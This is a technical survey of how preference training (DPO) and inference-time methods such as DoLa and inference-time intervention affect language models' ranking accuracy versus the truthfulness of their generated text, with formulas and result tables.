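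Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model on prompts that each come with a preferred text w and a rejected text l. It also uses a fixed copy of the model from before this training, called the reference model. If π is the likelihood that the model in training gives a text after the prompt, and π_ref is the reference model's likelihood, the loss for one pair is

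$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right]\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Both fractions equal 1 at the start, so the loss begins at log 2, or 0.69. It falls whenever the preferred text gains on the rejected one, even if the rejected one stays far more likely.

Chen and colleagues worked out how far the loss must fall before the order of the two texts changes. If the rejected text starts with a lead of c in log-likelihood, the model ranks the pair correctly only once

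$$L \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

If β is 0.1 and c is 20, the preferred text starts 20 points behind the rejected text in log-probability. A long answer can easily have a gap this large, since twenty extra tokens with an average log-probability of −1 are enough. The loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.13 before the preferred text becomes more likely than the rejected text. At a loss of 0.20, the gap has shrunk to about 5 points, but the rejected text is still more than a hundred times as likely.

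Real training runs mostly stop before that point. Chen and colleagues trained three models with DPO on a set of human preferences. In the run they describe in most detail, which used the open model Pythia 2.8B, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had changed order when the loss on held-out pairs reached its minimum. The loss had fallen mainly because the model widened the gap between the texts in pairs it already ranked correctly.

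This helps explain why preference-tuned models misrank so many pairs. Most of the models Chen and colleagues tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. Three other tuned models scored close to Zephyr-7B-DPO on the same pairs, where it got 54% right by length-normalised score and 42% by raw likelihood. The raw scores are probably below 50% because people tend to prefer longer answers, which have lower likelihoods.

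Perfect training would do much better. If a share α of raters prefers w, then under the usual assumptions about preferences the best possible model satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(w)}{\pi^*(l)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the example with a lead of 20, this model would rank the preferred text first if more than 88% of raters chose it. Chen and colleagues calculate that perfect training would give Zephyr a raw ranking accuracy between 90% and 100%, depending on β.

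The pairs in these experiments reflect which text people preferred, not which was true. A rater may choose a friendly, well-organised answer that contains an error. The results therefore show how training on pairs affects likelihoods, but they don't measure whether the model ranks true statements above false ones.

### Ranking accuracy and win rate

To see whether tuned models write better answers, researchers usually measure the win rate. The tuned model and a competitor answer the same prompts, and a person or another model picks the better answer each time. If y is the tuned model's answer to prompt x and y₀ is the competitor's, the win rate is

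$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,y_0}\big[P(y \text{ preferred to } y_0 \mid x)\big]$$

where the average covers the prompts and the answers that each model actually writes.

Chen and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy and win rate while training Pythia 2.8B, using GPT-4 to judge 500 answers for the win rate. Early in training, both measures rose. As the model's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling, so this wasn't ordinary overfitting. In a separate set of runs, they varied how strongly the reference model affected the loss, and the two measures rose together when its influence was stronger.

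In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) explain why ranking accuracy and win rate can differ. Ranking accuracy gives every test pair equal weight, even if the model would almost never write either text. They prove that only win rate, or a close variant of it, both rises with the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer and weights each comparison in proportion to how often its prompt and answers occur.

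The factual accuracy of generation also depends on how often the model writes each text, so the same argument applies to facts. In the invented example below, training corrects the model's ranking of a true and a false test sentence, but most of the probability moves to other false texts.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True test sentence | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| False test sentence | 0.12 | 0.01 |
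| All other true texts | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| All other false texts | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| True test sentence ranks first? | No | Yes |
| Share of claims that are true | 60% | 35% |

The DPO loss on this pair would fall, because the true sentence lost half of its probability and the false one lost eleven-twelfths.

Training a model directly on win rate avoids this mismatch in principle, but is hard to do well. Zhang and Ranganath tried 36 versions on one preference dataset, and the trained models' win rates over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%. A win rate below 50% means training made the answers worse by the judge's standard.

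### Where the lost probability goes

Several research groups had noticed that the preferred text often loses probability during DPO training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied this in the simplest setting they could find. Each prompt asked the model to reply with one word showing whether it agreed with a statement. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, with one preferred and one rejected word. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

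| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" with a space before it |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" and other spellings of "sure" |

When the probability moves to another spelling of the same word, the reader gets the same answer as before. Likewise, a true sentence can lose probability to its own paraphrases without changing T, the total probability of true texts. But when the probability moves from "No" to "Yes", the model's answer reverses.

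A small invented model shows how a reversal can happen. Its internal state is a single number h, and it scores each word by multiplying h by that word's number, which is 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". With h at −1, it answers "Never" 59% of the time, "No" 36% and "Yes" 5%. Training it to rank "No" above "Never" raises h, because raising h lowers the score of "Never" faster than the score of "No", but this also raises the score of "Yes". With h at 2, the model ranks "No" above "Never" as intended, but it answers "Yes" almost 98% of the time.

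Real models use long lists of numbers instead of one, but the same thing can happen if the two texts have similar internal states. Razin and colleagues measure the similarity with

$$\text{CHES} = \langle s_w, s_l\rangle - \lVert s_w\rVert^2$$

where s_w and s_l are the sums of the model's internal states over the positions in each text. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred texts lost, and with the lowest scores the preferred texts gained. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict the loss.

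The effect also changed longer answers. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct solely to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. The model refused 74.4% of the training requests before training and only 33.4% after. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop.

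These experiments were about agreement and refusal rather than facts, but they suggest a risk in training on pairs like those in FACTOR, which match each true sentence with a false one in nearly the same words. Wording alone is a poor guide to how serious the risk is, so judging it would require measuring the model's internal states for the pairs. A similar problem appeared in the RankAlign experiments, where a model began answering "No" to every correct answer even though the ordering of its answers had improved.

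### Training on pairs ordered by truth

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used DPO to train Llama models with 7 billion parameters to write more factually. The models wrote several biographies of the same person, or several answers to the same medical question. Software split each text into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. In every pair of texts written for the same prompt, the one with the larger share of supported claims became the preferred text. The researchers then tested the trained models on people and medical conditions that weren't in the training data.

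The table compares these models with versions that had only learned to imitate the sampled texts. The counts are averages per text.

| Model and task | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.8 → 14.8 | 12.2 → 3.8 | 56.8% → 81.2% |
| Llama-1, medical answers | 10.8 → 10.9 | 6.3 → 4.5 | 63.0% → 70.7% |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 | 70.1% → 89.5% |
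| Llama-2, medical answers | 11.8 → 12.5 | 6.8 → 3.5 | 63.5% → 78.3% |

The number of correct claims rose in all four cases, so the models didn't become more accurate by leaving correct claims out. Accuracy also rose when people checked texts from the Llama-1 models, from 58.2% to 84.6% for biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% for medical answers. The gain therefore wasn't just an effect of training and testing with the same software.

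Tian and colleagues also tried a method that needs no reference text. They turned each claim into a question, sampled twenty answers, and scored the claim by the share that gave the most common answer. For Llama-2's biographies, this cut the average number of incorrect claims from 5.2 to 2.1, but correct claims also fell, from 12.2 to 11.3. For Llama-1's medical answers, incorrect claims rose slightly. A model can give the same false answer repeatedly, so agreement between samples is a less reliable sign of truth than agreement with Wikipedia.

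This is the best evidence that training on factual comparisons can make writing truer. But Tian and colleagues didn't test how the models ranked statements, so it isn't clear how much the ranking changed or whether that change improved the writing. If DPO reordered as few pairs as it did in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the writing improved without much change in ranking accuracy. Each model also trained on samples of its own writing, so it learned to avoid errors it was likely to make.

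Later work refined how researchers choose the pairs. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) samples ten answers per prompt and picks the pair with the largest difference in factual precision, provided the difference exceeds 0.1 and the lengths differ by no more than 10%. The length limit makes it harder for a model to learn that shorter answers are preferred. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses several automatic measures to decide which of two summaries is more faithful to its source, since any one measure can be wrong.

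*Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses errors in preferred texts. Suppose the preferred biography has nine true sentences and one false one, and the rejected biography has six true and four false. Ordinary DPO encourages the false sentence in the preferred biography and discourages the six true sentences in the rejected one. Mask-DPO trains only on the nine true sentences in the preferred biography and the four false ones in the rejected biography.

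### Steering a model as it writes

Researchers can also change a model's answers without retraining it. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained probes on the outputs of LLaMA-7B's attention heads, small components that carry information between positions in the text. The best probe correctly classified 83.3% of held-out answers to TruthfulQA questions as true or false.

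For each of the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, Li and colleagues found the direction from the average output for false answers to the average output for true ones. While the model writes, their method adds

$$\alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

to the output of head h at every token. Here θ_h is the direction, σ_h is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and α sets the strength. They chose a strength of 15 after a search. Higher values made answers more truthful but also produced "I have no comment" more often.

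DoLa changes the final calculation instead. A model processes text in a series of layers, and software can turn any layer's state into next-token probabilities. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, observed that factual words often gain probability in the later layers. At each token, their method finds the earlier layer M whose probabilities differ most from those of the final layer N, then scores each token x by

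$$\log\frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}$$

The method excludes any token whose final-layer probability is less than a tenth of the top token's, because a tiny probability can produce a large ratio by chance.

Suppose a model is completing a sentence about the capital of Washington State. The earlier layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.50 and "Olympia" 0.10, while the final layer gives them 0.50 and 0.40. Ordinary greedy decoding uses only the final layer, so it writes "Seattle". DoLa divides each name's final-layer probability by its earlier-layer probability, which gives 1 for "Seattle" and 4 for "Olympia". "Olympia" therefore gets 80% of the probability that the two names share.

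Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. It usually makes the model slightly worse, so it is useful as an experiment in the opposite direction. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) tested models at their usual 16 bits per weight and at 4 or 2 bits.

All three studies used both parts of TruthfulQA. The table shows changes in percentage points from the unmodified model. "Ranking" is the share of questions for which the true answer has the highest likelihood. "Truthful" counts written answers without a false claim, including refusals, and the next column counts only those that are also informative. In the last column, "part" means that ranking and informative truth move in opposite directions, or that only one of them moves by at least a point.

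| Change | Model | Ranking | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Ranking and informative truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on true answers | LLaMA-7B | −1.5 | +15.5 | +5.6 | Part |
| Inference-time intervention | LLaMA-7B | +0.2 | +17.5 | +13.0 | Part |
| Inference-time intervention | Alpaca | +4.1 | +33.9 | +32.6 | Together |
| Inference-time intervention | Vicuna | +5.6 | +33.0 | +22.5 | Together |
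| DoLa | LLaMA-7B | +6.6 | +11.7 | +13.9 | Together |
| DoLa | LLaMA-13B | +0.6 | +10.0 | +12.2 | Part |
| DoLa | LLaMA-33B | −1.2 | −6.1 | +17.4 | Part |
| DoLa | LLaMA-65B | +0.3 | +4.1 | +14.4 | Part |
| Contrastive decoding | LLaMA-13B | −3.9 | +16.5 | +12.0 | Part |
| Contrastive decoding | LLaMA-33B | +1.3 | +19.0 | +5.0 | Together |
| 4-bit weights (AWQ) | Llama-3.1-8B | −2.2 | −0.5 | −2.6 | Together |
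| 2-bit weights (AQLM-PV, 1×16) | Llama-3.1-8B | −6.7 | −0.4 | +9.9 | Part |
| 2-bit weights (AQLM-PV, 2×8) | Llama-3.1-8B | −8.0 | −3.9 | −0.2 | Part |

Ranking accuracy and the truthfulness of written answers move in different directions in eight of the thirteen rows. Some of these cases are weak evidence because the changes are small, and one percentage point is only about eight questions. The result for inference-time intervention on LLaMA-7B also depends on the set-up. When Li and colleagues used half of the questions to find the directions, instead of 5%, ranking accuracy rose by 3.1 points and truthful answers by 13.5. The large differences are harder to dismiss. For example, the 2-bit model's ranking accuracy fell by 6.7 points, while its rate of informative true answers rose by 9.9.

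### Refusals hide part of the effect

With DoLa, LLaMA-33B gave fewer truthful answers but more that were both true and informative. These results are compatible because "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and DoLa cut the share of questions answered that way from 38.1% to 8.2%. Excluding these refusals gives a figure close to the factual accuracy of generation. The figures below are calculated from the published percentages and assume that the judge counted every refusal as truthful.

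| Model | Unmodified | With DoLa | Gain in accuracy | Change in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 28.3% | 41.7% | 13.4 points | +6.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 34.4% | 47.7% | 13.3 points | +0.6 |
| LLaMA-33B | 39.4% | 52.5% | 13.1 points | −1.2 |
| LLaMA-65B | 38.4% | 52.0% | 13.6 points | +0.3 |

DoLa improved the models' answers by almost the same amount at every size, but its effect on ranking accuracy ranged from a clear gain to a slight loss. If better ranking had caused the truer answers, the 7B model's answers should have improved far more than the others', because its ranking accuracy rose the most.

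Contrastive decoding raised the share of questions that LLaMA-33B declined to answer from 38.1% to 62.7%. This explains why the share of truthful answers rose by 19 points, but the share that were both true and informative rose by only 5.

Refusals also complicate the quantisation results. Only 27% of the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B's answers were informative, compared with 44% for the 2-bit version that did better. Its gain may come from answering more often rather than more accurately, and Fu and colleagues don't report enough to separate the two.

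### How DoLa affects the ranking score

DoLa seems to improve ranking much more on MC2, the true answers' share of the total likelihood of the listed answers. For LLaMA-7B, it raised MC2 from 40.6% to 63.8%. But we may learn little about the models from this score. The studies by Chuang and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues report MC2 with DoLa for twelve models or quantised versions in total, and all twelve scores lie between 62% and 67%. Without DoLa, the same models scored between 41% and 59%.

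DoLa's treatment of excluded tokens may explain this. The model can't choose these tokens when it writes, but the answers in a ranking test may contain them. Chuang and colleagues gave each one a score of −1,000 to keep the answer's likelihood finite. One such token outweighs all the ordinary tokens when the scores are summed, so the ranking may depend mainly on which answer has the fewest excluded tokens, a factor that doesn't arise when the model writes.

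Chuang and colleagues also found gains on FACTOR. Accuracy on the Wikipedia items rose by 3.6 points for the two smaller models, but by less than a point for the two larger ones. These gains can't be matched with the written answers to TruthfulQA, because the method compared the final layer with layers in the lower part of the model for FACTOR and with layers in the upper part for TruthfulQA.

Results on longer texts are mixed. Tian and colleagues applied DoLa to the Llama-1 model that had only learned to imitate sampled texts. The share of correct claims rose from 56.8% to 75.4% in biographies but fell from 63.0% to 57.6% in medical answers. Inference-time intervention, with new directions learned from each task's training texts, raised the share to 66.9% in biographies and left it almost unchanged in medical answers, but it reduced the number of correct claims in both tasks.

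### Better prediction without better text

Retrieval can change a model's probabilities without changing its weights. The nearest-neighbour method in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, which lowered perplexity without a matching gain in the text, looks up passages whose context resembles the current text and notes which token came next in each. If p_kNN is the distribution of those tokens and p_LM is the model's own, the new probability is

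$$p(x) = \lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(x) + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(x)$$

where λ sets the weight of the retrieved passages. The method could even make open-ended text worse.

One possible reason for the mismatch is that in perplexity tests, the model always continues from text that a person wrote. When the model writes, the search starts from the model's own text, and a mistake there can retrieve unsuitable passages. The same difference could affect ranking tests such as FACTOR, where another retrieval method raised accuracy.

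### Whether ranking was the cause

The steering experiments show that a model's written answers can become more truthful without a matching rise in its ranking accuracy. The likelihoods it assigns to true and false statements may still have changed, because ranking accuracy changes only when their order does. A true answer could have gone from much less likely than a false one to only slightly less likely. The model would still fail that item, but sampling would produce the true answer more often.

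Evidence that a better ranking makes writing truer is harder to find. Ranking and writing both improved in some of the experiments, but the interventions also changed how often the models declined to answer, and factuality training made their style less conversational. Any of these changes could have affected the measured truthfulness. Chen and colleagues report the clearest case of ranking improving while writing got worse, but they measured preferences rather than facts.

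A more direct test would train two copies of a model on the same pairs of true and false texts, with DoLa switched off. One copy would learn from correct labels and the other from randomly shuffled ones, so any difference in their writing would have to come from the labels. Researchers would also need to test how each copy ranks new pairs, and count true, false and neutral texts separately. Choosing the pairs would be difficult. If the true and false texts differ in style, the model may learn the style. If they are nearly identical, training may make both less likely and some other text more likely.
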